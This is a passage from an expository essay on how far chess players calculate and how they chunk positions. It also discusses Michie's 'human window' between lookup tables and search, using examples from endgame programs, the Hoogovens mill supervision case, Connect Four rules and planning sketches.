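Average depth increased by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. Charness had found about 0.5 in 1981 with weaker players and other positions. These are small differences between players of very different strength. Depth also explains only part of the masters' advantage. Ratings accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still accounted for 18 per cent after Gobet controlled for depth and the number of positions considered. Connors, Burns and Campitelli later repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players in *Expertise in complex decision making*. They found that the strongest players searched faster, but their results otherwise supported his conclusions.

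But de Groot's position may have been too easy to make masters look as far ahead as they could. Gobet notes that a player who knew enough could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that stronger players looked much further. Some of the figures for strong masters were ten times higher than in earlier studies. So the five plies in Gobet's table are how far masters chose to look in one position, and they may be able to look much further.

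*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports something similar in gem-collecting puzzles that required plans of one to eight steps. At every level, the model that planned exactly as far as the puzzle required best matched people's first attempts. People can apparently plan eight steps ahead when they have to, at least when no opponent interferes.

### What a master sees as one thing

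Masters do all this with an ordinary working memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon had chess players rebuild a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, and copy a position that stayed in view. In both tasks they studied which pieces the players placed together. The master placed pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. When the pieces were arranged at random, he had little or no advantage over a novice. This is good evidence that his skill lay in patterns he had learned from real games, because a better general memory would have helped with random positions too.

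Chase and Simon thought a chunk held at most five or six pieces. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, describe later evidence for larger units called templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000 and are rough because they come from computer simulations of the memory task.

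Players also memorise whole sequences. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with the published theory of openings, the first phase of a game, and recorded where a player first departed from it. Stronger players followed it for longer. With some assumptions about how often the lines branch, they estimated that a master knows about 100,000 opening moves by heart. So a person can follow a very long sequence if she learned it in advance. This knowledge is rather like the child's card in the counter game, since a move learned for one opening line does not carry over to another. Players have little reason to memorise rare endings such as queen against two bishops, or to build up chunks for them.

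### Long lines and bushy trees

A long line can be easy to follow. Suppose White has rooks on g4 and h1, with the white king out of the way, and Black has only a king, on b5. (A rook moves any distance along a row or column.) White checks with a rook on h5. The black king has to move to the sixth row, because the rook on g4 guards the fourth. White then checks on g6, h7 and g8, each time with the rook that is further behind, and the last check is mate. The line is seven plies long. Black has two or three choices at each turn, which allow 22 different games. But White's four moves are the same in all of them, and a beginner who has seen the idea once can foresee the end from the start.

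If every reply needed a different answer, the player would have to follow the 22 games separately, and the number of positions in such a tree grows very quickly. Gobet's masters considered about 58 positions each. That would be enough for a single line of 58 plies, but not quite enough for a tree five plies deep with two options at every turn, which has 62 positions. With three options at every turn, 58 positions would cover three plies and part of the fourth. A typical middlegame position allows about 30 moves, so looking at every move for two plies means considering 930 positions.

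Masters reach an average depth of five plies because they ignore almost all the possible moves. In Gobet's experiment, they considered about three first moves and kept returning to the same one, while class A players considered six or seven and jumped between them more. The masters' deepest line was 14 plies long, but 58 positions can cover only a small part of the tree around it.

Crichton and colleagues offer some evidence that keeping one's place in a tree is itself a burden. In their third experiment, 12 people could reveal any blurred line of a program by pointing at it. In 45 per cent of attempts, people started at the top and calculated each value in turn. In the rest, they started from the final line and worked back to the values it depended on, which meant keeping track of a branching path. They returned to each line an average of 1.37 more times when working back than when starting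 at the top. The researchers took these returns as signs of forgetting, though people may also look at a line again to check it. The difference disappeared in a fourth experiment, which split the program into parts that people could view only one at a time.

Good players also know when to stop calculating. The deepest line in Gobet's experiment, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that the player went on so long because he could not judge any position before the last one, a very simple endgame. A master would have recognised a win or a loss much earlier, just as anyone who knows the rule of the counter game can stop at a pile of 12.

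Familiar patterns can also lead players to choose a longer mate over a shorter one. Gobet cites experiments by Pertti Saariluoma in which players had two ways to give mate. Masters usually chose the familiar way even though it took more moves. This choice would be an inaccuracy according to an endgame table that counts moves to mate, but a master can follow the longer line with less effort.

### Two per cent per step

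Small errors add up over a long chain. Suppose a person gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and that a slip at one step makes a slip at any other neither more nor less likely. Then the chance of getting all n steps right is:

P = 0.98ⁿ

If a person has an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each step right, the chance of following 20 steps without a mistake is about 67 per cent, and for 66 steps it is about 26 per cent. The longest wins with two bishops against a knight take 66 moves, but that counts only White's moves. With Black's 65 replies there are 131 steps, and the chance falls to about 7 per cent. To have an even chance of getting 66 steps right, a person would need to be about 99 per cent accurate at each one.

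People in Crichton's second experiment made 101 errors in roughly 1,070 lines, an accuracy of about 90.5 per cent, which is well below 98 per cent. At that rate, only about one in seven 20-step chains would be entirely correct. But they were holding up to ten unrelated values in memory, so a chess player who recognises the patterns in a position should do better.

The assumption that slips are independent is doubtful. In a 1978 study of mental arithmetic described by Crichton and colleagues, Graham Hitch found that people became more likely to forget an intermediate result with each calculation they made after it. Someone adding 138 and 326 in her head may work out the last digit first and forget it while working out the others. If the later steps of a chain depend on early results, people will be more likely to slip on them than on the first steps, and the formula overestimates how reliably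 people can follow the chain.

Differences in accuracy between people raise the share of attempts at a long sequence that are free of errors. Suppose half of a group gets 99.5 per cent of steps right and the other half 96.5 per cent, for an average of 98 per cent. The first half would complete 66 steps without error about 72 per cent of the time and the second half about 10 per cent, which averages to 41 per cent. If everyone were 98 per cent accurate, the figure would be 26 per cent. Average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular person will do.

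In a game, a move that isn't the best may still be good enough. Every winning position in the counter game has exactly one winning move, but in chess endgames several moves often keep the win, and a player who picks a slower one only takes longer to win. If one slip in ten gave the win away, a player with 98 per cent accuracy would lose it at about one move in 500 and would get through 66 moves about 88 per cent of the time. The one in ten is only an illustration, and slower moves would make the game longer than 66 moves. A person checking a proof, or an AI system's long written reasoning, may have less room for error, because one false step can undo the conclusion.

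### What paper and a board can do

Crichton and colleagues think that many of their results would have been quite different if people could have written the values down, and they recommend that programming tools give readers somewhere to do this. In chess, the board shows the current position, so players have to imagine only the moves still to come. With a second board for trying out moves and a notebook for the options already checked, a player hardly needs to remember anything, however long the line is, and can check a win of 66 moves one move at a time.

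Notes help less when there are many sequences to check. Three choices at each of 20 turns produce about 3.5 billion sequences, and a person checking one per second would need about 110 years. She can write down where she is in the tree, but to finish she needs a reason to skip most of it.

The purpose of a move is also missing from a written record unless somebody adds it. Roycroft's three readers had all 71 moves of the queen's win on paper and still could not agree on how they were organised. Even in the counter game a full record can leave a reader in the dark. Here is the size of the pile after each ply of one game that the first player won from 21:

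20, 17, 16, 14, 12, 11, 8, 5, 4, 2, 0

Nobody has to remember anything to check that each player took one, two or three counters each time. But a reader who does this will find no mistakes and may still not know why the first player won. If she writes the number of counters left after each of the first player's moves on a separate line, she gets 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0.

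## Is there a form between table and search that people can use?

The list 20, 16, 12, 8, 4, 0 is neither a table of moves nor a search. It gives the player targets and leaves a small sum for each turn: if the opponent has left 18, how many counters must go to reach 16? Michie hoped that much harder problems also had forms like this, with part of the answer stored and part left to work out. His argument has five steps:

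1. Programs that play equally well can divide the work differently between calculation and memory.
2. People can understand programs near the search end of this range, but cannot carry them out.
3. People can carry out programs near the table end, but cannot see the reasons for the moves.
4. For some tasks, the understandable programs and the executable ones overlap. The overlap is the human window.
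5. Where people have to supervise a machine, its program should lie in the window.

Programs between a pure table and a pure search do exist. Michie (1968), in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed that computers should routinely shift from calculating answers to looking them up. Each function would have a "rule part" that calculates answers and a "rote part" that stores them for later lookup. A program of this kind for the counter game would search the first time it was given a pile of 12, and after that it would look up the stored result that 12 is lost.

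The limits on human search are also easy to believe. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, estimate that people make about 18 mental discriminations per second, give or take half, and note that a search tree may contain a million or a hundred million positions. Even if one discrimination were enough to judge a position, a person working without a break would need 15 hours for the smaller tree and 64 days for the larger one.

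Michie and Johnston are stricter than van Emden and Vellino about what counts as understandable. Van Emden and Vellino call a search program intelligible because its principle is simple. Michie and Johnston consider someone who wants to know the reason for a particular move. A table gives her too little information, and a search program can only print its whole tree, which is far too much. They compare this overload to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The stricter standard seems right for a supervisor, because she has to judge particular decisions.

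### Four programs for queen against rook

Van Emden and Vellino describe four ways to program the ending of king and queen against king and rook, including the table and the full search.

The third starts from the table and shrinks it. For each move m, the programmer collects all the positions in which m is the best move:

pos(m) = {p : the table pairs p with m}

A learning program then looks for features that these positions share and replaces their entries with a rule that tests for those features. In the counter game, the best move is "take one" at 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, which are all one more than a multiple of four. Similar rules cover "take two" and "take three", so three rules replace 16 entries.

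This may work less well in chess. Taking one counter always has the same purpose, but moving the queen to d5 may give check in one position and guard a square in another. A learning program may find a combination of features that identifies every position where the move is best, but a player may have no name for what those positions have in common.

The fourth program starts from the search. A chess expert divides the ending into smaller games, each with its own goal: a set of positions from which the rest of the win is easier. The program uses a few simple tests to decide which smaller game suits the position, then searches only that game's tree.

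This saves a lot of work because the number of lines grows exponentially with depth. With three options at every turn, four searches of five plies cover 4 × 3⁵ = 972 lines, while a single search of 20 plies covers about 3.5 billion. In the counter game, someone who knows the six targets can check the whole win from 21 by trying 45 sequences of one or two plies instead of 223,317 complete games.

| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can people understand it? | Can people carry it out? |
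|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | Least | Most | Yes | No |
| Classes of position paired with smaller games | Little | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Classes of position paired with moves | More | Little | If the classes make sense to them | Yes |
| Table | Most | Least | No | Yes |

The answers in the table are van Emden and Vellino's, except that they are more hopeful about the classes in the third program than the table suggests. They also warn against dividing the ending into hundreds of tiny games, because each might be easy to understand but nobody could remember which to play when.

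They place the fourth program in the window by argument, and did not teach it to anyone to see whether she could then win. (Later researchers did run experiments of this kind, and called the limits they found a cognitive window.)

### Is the cheapest program also the clearest?

Van Emden and Vellino claim that concepts save money. Suppose we plot every program for the ending on a graph, with processing on one axis and memory on the other, and cross out each program that another one beats. The remaining programs form a curve. On logarithmic axes it bends towards the corner where both are low, because savings become harder to find near either end. The computers available at a given price form a curve that bends the other way. At the lowest price at which the curves meet, they touch somewhere in the middle, where the programs with rules and goals are.

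But a program without any concepts can also fall between a table and a search. A programmer could delete every entry in Thompson's table with Black to move and have the program recover the missing values by looking a ply or two ahead. The program would need about half the memory and more calculation, but it would contain no more concepts than before. Van Emden and Vellino explain the shape of their curve with two general techniques, storing answers for reuse and compressing data, neither of which requires concepts.

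Their calculation also leaves out the expert's time. According to Michie and Johnston, Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had the machine work out every position. Van Emden and Vellino concede that even the cheapest real computers can now play this ending from the full table, so nobody needs to look for the concepts to save money on hardware.

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) measured the trade-off between time and memory on one chess task, classifying positions. He compared minimax search, a lookup table and a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the position, by multiplying the time each took by the memory it used. The search took 7.67 milliseconds and had a memory figure of 2.1, giving a product of 16.1. A hand-coded version was about 30 per cent less efficient than the tree, and about 400 per cent less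 efficient on a harder problem.

The product is a rough measure, since it stays the same when a program becomes twice as fast and twice as large. It also measures only the machine's use of time and memory. Michie himself listed intelligibility to the user as an aim for learning programs, separate from accuracy, speed and cost.

Two years later, he and Johnston went further and argued that people will not be able to follow a program tuned to make the best use of a machine. They thought designers must give up some performance to keep programs clear, and that this was worthwhile because the cost of machines keeps falling while the cost of people does not.

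Both generalisations look too strong. The rule "leave a multiple of four" is the smallest program for the counter game, one of the fastest, and the easiest to understand. Böck's table for Connect Four is also highly compressed, but it contains nothing a player would recognise. So knowing how efficient a program is helps very little in predicting whether people will understand it.

### Trouble at a steel mill

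Michie's best-known example of why the window matters comes from a Dutch steel company, Hoogovens. In a hot-strip mill, a slab of hot steel runs through one set of rollers after another. Each set makes the steel thinner and longer, so the next set has to turn faster. Errors in these speeds can stop the whole line, which is very expensive.

In 1975 Hoogovens opened a computer-controlled mill at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam. Human operators watched and could override the computer if they suspected a fault. Managers expected productivity to rise, but it fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

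Van Emden and Vellino retell the story from Hedley Voysey's 1977 *New Scientist* article. In their version, the operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when the computer was doing better than they could. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to step in when they were needed.

The part of Voysey's article that Michie and Johnston quote covers only the second half of this story. In that half, the operators became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control posts empty. They did not fully understand the theory behind the computer's programs, and they usually waited until things were clearly going wrong before intervening. The account of their early, mistaken interventions comes from van Emden and Vellino's retelling, which they describe as rough.

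Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the design of the interface between the operators and the machine. They wanted displays that would help the operators understand the computer's decisions, which supports Michie's reading. But the new design had also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the strip they were supposed to control, and a more understandable program would not have fixed that.

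Lack of practice may have mattered too. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote about automation in process plants, noted that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, yet still expect them to take over in abnormal conditions. People who only monitor a machine lack the knowledge and practice to do this. If she is right, the operators at IJmuiden might have reacted too late even to a program they understood perfectly. The case shows that supervision can fail badly, but we can't tell from it how much the program's opacity contributed.

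It also suggests that supervisors may not need a program that they could carry out themselves. The operators only had to tell when a roller speed was wrong, not calculate every speed by hand. Michie used a standard closer to this in his work on expert systems, which are programs that give advice as a specialist would. He asked whether the specialist understood the program's rules and could check them mentally. Checking an occasional decision is less work than making all of them, so people may be able to supervise some programs whose work they could not do themselves.

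Michie and Johnston wanted programs to be in the window when a problem is so hard that people and machines must work on it together, or when lives depend on the answer. But if a program schedules jobs better than a project director does, they saw little reason for her to ask how. They mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its diagnoses. Doctors used it only under pressure from higher authority. This is evidence that doctors distrust such programs, but an explanation might have made them more willing to use it without improving the doctors' diagnoses.

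### Can the two ranges fail to meet?

The argument doesn't guarantee an overlap, and Michie treated the existence of a window as a question to settle for each task. An arbitrary task will usually have none, as a simple count shows. Suppose a task has 100 situations, with two possible actions in each. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, but fewer than 2⁶¹ rules can be written in 60 binary digits or less, so at most one strategy in about 550 billion has a rule that short. A person could still carry out any of the others from a printed list, but nearly all of them would have no pattern to understand.

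Chess is not arbitrary in this way, because its rules and minimax together give a short, complete description of perfect play. But following that description takes far too long. A description that people can use must be both short and quick to follow, and counting can't show whether a particular ending has one.

The endings most likely to lack a form between table and search that people can use are the ones Roycroft and his correspondents could not master. In the win with two bishops against a knight, a program that paired positions with smaller games would need goals for the fourth phase, where Roycroft found none. If none exist, the program would have to fall back on a search too deep for a person.

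There may also be a form between table and search that people can use for a good strategy, even where there is none for a perfect one. Michie's range consists of programs that are equally complete and correct, which is more than most players need. But a good but slower plan doesn't help a person supervising a machine that plays perfectly, because she may understand the plan very well and still be unable to tell whether the machine's next move is very good or a mistake.

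### Does training move the window?

Michie and Johnston wrote that designers must change machines' mental structures because people's cannot be changed, but their own account of calculating prodigies suggests that this is only partly true. Prodigies quickly find a plan that makes the arithmetic trivial, much as anyone can work out 48 × 25 by taking a quarter of 4,800. They are not especially fast at the arithmetic itself. People can therefore learn to get much more out of each step of thinking, though the basic speed of thought may be fixed.

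The same goes for chess. "Keep Black out of Lolli's formation" is a single instruction to a master, but a beginner would have to check the squares one by one. Whether a program is inside the window therefore depends on the person using it, and it makes little sense to call a program understandable without saying to whom.

Training can't move the window very far towards search, though. Suppose a player knew enough to ignore all but one in a thousand of the positions in a tree of a hundred million. At 18 discriminations per second, working through the remaining 100,000 without error would still take her an hour and a half for a single move.

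Chess training can also make a machine's play harder to follow. Players learn that the defender in queen against rook should never separate the king and rook, because the rook needs the king's protection. Thompson's program kept separating them. This would not have seemed odd to a beginner, but it looked bizarre to Berliner and Day, who repeatedly missed the best reply.

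## How is a strategy condensed into an ordered list of goals?

A player who has divided an ending into smaller games can use a ranked list of goals to decide which one to play. At each turn she starts at the top and checks whether she can achieve the first goal within a few moves, whatever her opponent does. If she can't, she checks the second, and so on. Once she has achieved a goal, she goes back to the top.

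For the counter game, the list of goals is: leave 0 counters, leave 4, leave 8, and so on up to 20. With seven counters on the table, a player can't leave 0, so she tries the next goal and leaves 4. Because the list contains the plan, she only has to search one ply to find her move. Chess needs goals that are harder to state and a slightly deeper search.

### Rook against king

*Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) describes an early chess program of this kind, which Huberman wrote in 1968. She sorted positions into ranked stages based on textbook advice, and the program searched for a way to force a better position. Michie and a class of graduate students at the University of Illinois later built Advice Language 1, a more flexible system in which a chess expert writes the goals and the computer finds the moves.

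A piece of advice in this language has four parts. The better goal is what the player wants to achieve. The holding goal is what must stay true in the meantime, for example that Black always has a legal move, since otherwise the game may end in a draw by stalemate. A move constraint restricts the first moves to try, and a depth bound limits the search.

The computer then tries to build a forcing tree, which contains one move for the player at each of her turns and every legal reply at each of her opponent's turns. She can force the better goal if every branch reaches it within the depth bound without ever breaking the holding goal. If the computer finds no such tree, it moves on to the next piece of advice.

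Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist from Ljubljana, wrote five pieces of advice for mating with king and rook against a lone king. Niblett gives them in this order:

| Goal | What White has to achieve | First moves to try | Depth bound, in plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | Checkmate | Checks, then anything | 3 |
| Squeeze | Less room for the black king | Rook moves | 1 |
| Approach | White king nearer the critical square | King moves, diagonal ones first | 1 |
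| Keep room | Rook still between the kings, white king no further from the rook | King moves, diagonal ones first | 1 |
| Divide | Rook between the two kings | Anything | 5 |

The room is the number of squares in the rectangle to which the rook confines the black king. The critical square is the one inside that rectangle diagonally next to the rook. The white king can help the rook from there. Every goal except mate also requires White to keep the rook safe.

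*King rook* reproduces a slightly different version of this program, taken from Bratko's textbook on the programming language Prolog. In its example position, White has a king on d4 and a rook on e6, and Black's king is on c2. The rook confines the black king to columns a to d and rows 1 to 5, so the room is 4 × 5 = 20. The program skips the first goal because this version looks for a mate only when the black king is on the edge and the kings are close together. It can still squeeze by moving the rook to e3, which cuts the room to 4 × 2 = 8. If Black's king then goes to b2, the rook goes to c3 and the room shrinks to 2 × 2 = 4.

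Now suppose the black king goes to a2. The king is on the edge, so the program looks for a mate and finds none. The program can't squeeze either, because a rook on b3 would be undefended and next to the black king. The next goal is to approach, so the white king moves to c4, closer to the critical square, b2.

The program searched beyond its own next move only when it looked for mate. A reader can also see the purpose of each white move, which would not be clear from a table of distances to mate. The room is a whole number, so White can shrink it only a finite number of times, which helps in proving that White always wins by following the list.

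### When sensible goals fail

A player who follows a list of sensible goals in a sensible order can still lose. Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, gives an example from noughts and crosses: win if you can; otherwise block the opponent's win; otherwise take the centre; otherwise prefer a corner to an edge.

But an opponent who moves first can beat a player who follows this list. The opponent takes a corner, and the player takes the centre. She takes the opposite corner, and he takes a third corner, following his list. She then takes the last corner, which blocks his line and threatens to complete two of her own, and he can stop only one. He could have drawn by taking an edge square on his second turn.

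Something similar happened in rook against knight, an ending that the side with the knight can often draw. Bratko's *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* gave advice for this side using fairly simple concepts, and reported that the program and a chess master performed about equally well. But Niblett built a table for the ending and found that even masters have trouble playing it correctly. He also found mistakes in Bratko's advice. Bratko wrote a second version, which Niblett showed was also wrong.

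Niblett concluded that trying to write correct advice for this ending led to a system that was hard to change in small steps and "conceptually opaque". Part of the trouble is that the knight's side has nothing to make progress towards. An attacker with a rook against a lone king can aim to reduce the number of squares left to the black king. But a defender has to keep the position drawn, and Niblett could say which positions were drawn only by looking them up.

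He did better with king and pawn against king, where he arranged the advice in a hierarchy so that he could add knowledge in a controlled way. So the form can work for more than one ending, but some endings need so many corrections that the list no longer helps the reader.

### Asking an expert what to aim for

Bratko had to think of his goals himself. In 2009 he, Matej Guid, Martin Možina and Aleksander Sadikov published a method in which a program gets the goals from an expert and uses a table to check them. They used it for checkmating with bishop and knight against a lone king. Textbooks teach this ending, but players find it difficult. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so Black's king heads for one of the other corners, and the win can take 33 moves.

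The program shows the expert a position and asks what White should aim for and why. The expert might answer that the black king is close to the edge but White's pieces do not yet confine it, so White should confine it. The program turns this into a rule:

*If the black king is near the edge and White's pieces do not confine it, then confine it.*

The first half contains the preconditions. The second half is a single progressive subgoal, meaning one that describes a change from the present position, such as bringing two pieces closer together or taking squares away from the king.

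The program then looks for other positions that meet the preconditions. It uses a shallow search to find moves that achieve the subgoal, and checks in the table how much closer each move brings the win. If a move that fits the rule turns out to be bad, the program shows the expert the position as a counterexample. The expert can add a precondition, choose another subgoal, or accept the move as good enough. The program then presents another position.

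It makes sense to get reasons for moves from strong players and test them against the table. Michie had found that experts can put only part of a complex skill into words, but most strong players can comment on a position in front of them. The table doesn't contain reasons for moves, but it is very useful for finding positions where a player's reason fails.

The method led to ten goals and a default. In shortened form, from the most to the least preferred, they are:

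1. Give mate, with one check from the bishop and one from the knight.
2. Once the black king has only the corner and a square beside it, get the knight ready for the mate.
3. Confine the black king to the smallest possible area beside the right corner.
4. Build a barrier around the right corner with the black king behind it, and shrink the area.
5. Approach the black king from the side nearer the centre.
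6. Block the black king's way to the wrong corner.
7. Drive the black king towards the right corner.
8. Drive the black king towards the edge.
9. Bring the white king closer to the black king.
10. Bring the knight closer to the black king.

The default, if White can achieve none of these, is to keep the kings close together.

When the pieces are scattered over the board, White may only be able to bring the king or the knight closer. She can then drive the black king to the edge, and so on up the list. If the black king escapes the barrier, White doesn't need a new plan, because she can go back down the list to the best goal she can still achieve. Eleven goals are more than most people can hold in working memory, but she can learn them in advance, and at any moment she chooses among only a few.

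Chess teachers and grandmasters who assessed the goals thought they were good teaching material. The teachers' opinion is useful because they know where pupils get stuck. But all the assessors could presumably win this ending already, and people who know a subject are poor judges of how clear an explanation will be to someone who doesn't. Testing the goals against Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require a trial with pupils.

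### What a simpler plan costs

The expert could accept a rule even if it wasted moves. In one position, the expert accepted a suggested goal that led to mate in 11 moves, although mate in 6 was possible. A pupil benefits more from a goal that can be applied in many positions than from saving five moves in a single position.

But the fifty-move rule limits how many moves she can waste. The longest wins with bishop and knight take 33 moves with best play, which leaves 17 to spare. If she always took 11 moves where 6 would do, those wins would take about 60 moves, and Black could claim a draw. A list of goals for this ending therefore has to lead to mate reasonably quickly as well as reliably.

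The ending of king and pawn against king gives an idea of how much more a player would have to learn to win as fast as possible. Bramer (1977), in *Representation of Knowledge for Chess Endgames*, sorted the positions of this ending into ranked classes. His program searches only one move ahead. It classifies each position it can reach and chooses the one in the highest class, using simple measures to break ties.

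Bramer wanted chess players to find the classes natural, and he wanted the size of the program to be in proportion to how hard players think the ending is. According to Niblett, Bramer's first program had 19 classes. It later turned out to contain an error, which he corrected with a twentieth class. A version that also played the fastest win every time needed 38. So the demand for optimal play nearly doubled the number of classes, in one of the simplest endings in chess. (Someone else might manage with fewer than 38, so the difference is only a rough guide.)

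The Dutch computer scientist Jaap van den Herik used Bramer's model for mating with bishop and knight and ended up with 28 classes. The Ljubljana list has ten goals for the same ending, but it leaves the player more to calculate. She must work out whether she can force each goal, whereas a player with ranked classes hardly needs to calculate but has to recognise more kinds of position. Which is easier probably depends on whether the player is better at remembering patterns or at looking ahead.

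Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, tried to get the divisions from the table without asking an expert. Their method uses the number of moves to the win in each position to split the ending into stages in which the player has different objectives. For each stage, a program learns a formula for scoring positions, and a minimax search uses the formula to choose moves. They intended it for endings such as rook against king and queen against rook, the ending in which Thompson's table had frustrated the masters.

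Like the goals for bishop and knight, these strategies are meant to reach each subgoal reliably, as a human expert would, but not necessarily quickly. The stages also have a firmer basis than the phases that two of Roycroft's correspondents saw in the long win with queen against two bishops, because the same procedure would divide the ending the same way each time. But where one scoring formula replaces another, somebody still has to compare the two and put the difference into words before the boundary becomes a goal that a player can name.

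### Answering in the same column

In Connect Four, a simple rule can determine who gets each remaining square. Allis calls the first player White and the second Black. Suppose every column has an even number of empty squares and it is White's turn. Whichever column White plays in, Black can drop a disc on top of White's. If Black keeps doing this, which Allis calls playing follow-up, White can't avoid getting all the remaining squares in odd rows while Black gets all those in even rows.

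In one of his examples, the players have dropped eight discs, six of which fill the middle column. White has 17 moves left and can play the columns in about 22.9 billion different orders. If Black plays follow-up, every order leads to the same full board, with no four in a row for either player. Black therefore has at least a draw, and a person can check this by filling in a single diagram. By contrast, Tromp needed about 40,000 hours of computing to find the result of every position with eight discs (*John's Connect Four Playground*).

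Follow-up can also win. Suppose five columns are full, b and f are empty, and a disc on either b2 or f2 would give Black four in a row. The players have dropped thirty discs, so it is White's turn. White has to play b1 or f1, and Black wins by dropping a disc on top. White may have several squares higher up in those columns that would complete a line, but the game ends before anyone reaches them. Allis notes that inexperienced players think White was unlucky in such games, though anyone who counts the squares can predict the result long before the end.

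But Black can't simply play follow-up from the start. White would get the whole bottom row and have four in a row almost at once. On a board with six columns and an even number of rows, a small change to the rule is enough to prevent this:

- In the two columns at each end, Black always answers in the same column.
- When White first plays in one of the two middle columns, Black plays in the other. After that, Black answers in the same column, or in the other middle column if the first is full.

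This strategy guarantees Black at least a draw on a six-column board with any even number of rows. Every horizontal line of four on such a board includes both middle columns, and Black's rule secures one of the two middle squares in each odd row and enough squares in even rows to block everything else. A person can learn the strategy in a minute and follow the proof in a few more minutes. The proof fails with a seventh column, because a horizontal line of four no longer has to include both middle columns.

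Allis wrote a program called VICTOR for the standard board, which has seven columns and six rows. It uses nine rules, each of which guarantees Black a square or a choice of squares. The simplest, Claimeven, applies when two empty squares are one above the other and the upper one is in an even row. Black can get the upper square by waiting for White to play the lower one. Another rule, Baseinverse, applies when two squares are both playable on the same turn. If White takes one, Black takes the other, so White can't complete a line that needs both.

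Black can't always use two rules together. If White plays b1, and one rule requires Black to answer on a1 while another requires b2, Black can follow only one of them. VICTOR therefore looks for a set of rules that don't conflict and that block every line White could still complete. If it finds one, Black can't lose. Otherwise, the program can't draw any conclusion about the position. Allis compares the method to a house of cards because the whole set fails if even one line is left unanswered.

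White can also use the rules after creating a threat in an odd row. Black doesn't want to play the square beneath it, so that column drops out of play with an odd number of empty squares. Black then has to move first in the other columns, and White can play follow-up there.

The nine rules settle the result on every smaller board that Allis tried. They were not strong enough for the standard board, so he added a search to prove that White wins. To play without long pauses, VICTOR also uses a stored list of about half a million of the game's 4.53 trillion positions, though it only needs the list to win as White.

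A person can therefore learn follow-up and the reasons for it, but not the whole of VICTOR's strategy. Each rule is short, but the program may find several hundred ways to apply the rules in a single position, and it has to choose a compatible set. The first player would have to do this at the end of a search, or else remember half a million positions. Allis's rules explain many positions completely and make the rest of the solution smaller, but the whole solution is still too large for a person.

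### The work left between goals

Two lists with the same number of goals can leave the player with very different amounts of work. "Take a square away from the king" may need one move, while "win the knight" may need fifty. Bratko's depth bounds for rook against king roughly measure this work. They are one ply for three of the goals, three plies for mate and five for getting the rook between the kings.

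In 2021 Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner proposed a more general measure in research on automated planning, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads to a goal, usually without an opponent. They call a list of steps a policy sketch. Each rule in a sketch names some features of the situation and how they should change. For example, suppose a robot arm has to uncover a block that lies under n others. One rule is enough for a sketch:

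*If n is greater than zero, make n smaller.*

The rule does not specify how the robot should do this. If its hand is empty, it can lift the top block immediately. If it is already holding a block, it first has to put that block down somewhere other than on the same pile.

Bonet and Geffner measure the difficulty of such a step by its width. They use a search that keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that has not appeared earlier in the search, such as "block A is on the table". If this is too strict to find the subgoal, the search can keep states with new pairs of facts, then new groups of three, and so on. The width is roughly the size of the groups the search has to track. The width of a sketch is that of its hardest step. Search time rises steeply with width, but for a given width it grows only moderately as the problem gets bigger.

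The robot's one-rule sketch has width one. Suppose we replace it with two rules, so that the robot lifts the top block if its hand is empty and puts the block down elsewhere if its hand is full. Every subgoal is then one action away, so the width is zero and the sketch is a complete strategy. Bonet and Geffner can therefore place a full strategy and a loose list of goals on the same scale, much as Michie wanted to do with tables and searches.

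Width is useful for detecting lists that are short only because they leave out the hard part. "Win the game" is a list with one goal, but its width would be high. However, width measures the work of a particular kind of computer search, so a step of low width may still be hard for a person who doesn't see the relevant facts. In chess, the opponent also chooses half of the moves, so a player needs an answer to every reply. For these reasons, we can't judge from width alone whether a pupil could use a list of chess goals.

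### Who supplies the vocabulary?

People supplied the concepts used by all the chess programs described here. "Room" and "critical square" came from Bratko, and the goals for bishop and knight were developed from an expert's answers. Sadikov and Bratko's program determines where the stages begin and end, but people usually supply the properties that such a program uses to build its formulas, such as the distance between the kings. Choosing these properties tends to take most of the effort in this kind of work.

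In planning research, Dominik Drexler, Jendrik Seipp and Geffner described a program in 2022 that learns sketches from small example problems. It creates its own features by combining relations in the problem's description. For instance, it can derive "the number of blocks above this one" from "is on top of". People still write the description, and the features may not be ones they would think of or find easy to name.

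Niblett chose chess partly because masters had been developing its theory for centuries. He remarked that other fields often lack such theory and people have to develop it painstakingly. The clear successes in chess are all in endings that players already knew how to win. Textbooks taught how to mate with a rook, or with a bishop and knight, long before anyone programmed these endings. The programs made human knowledge more exact and complete, which is useful, but they did not have to find new ideas.

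Connect Four is closer to a test case with no existing theory. Allis knew of no earlier research that used knowledge of the game, and most people who knew the game knew little about how to play it well. He found the four most basic rules, including Claimeven and Baseinverse, by thinking about his own play. Then he ran VICTOR on positions and looked at those where it failed. In one, Black was about to win on b2, but VICTOR still treated White's threats higher up in the same column as a problem. This led Allis to a new rule, Aftereven, which takes into account that play stops once someone wins. Other failures led him to the remaining four rules.

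Allis did by hand much the same thing that the Ljubljana program did with its expert 21 years later, except that he was his own expert. So the method can produce a new theory as well as record an old one, at least when someone can look at a failure and see what is missing from the rules. Allis stopped looking for more rules when the new ones applied only in special situations.

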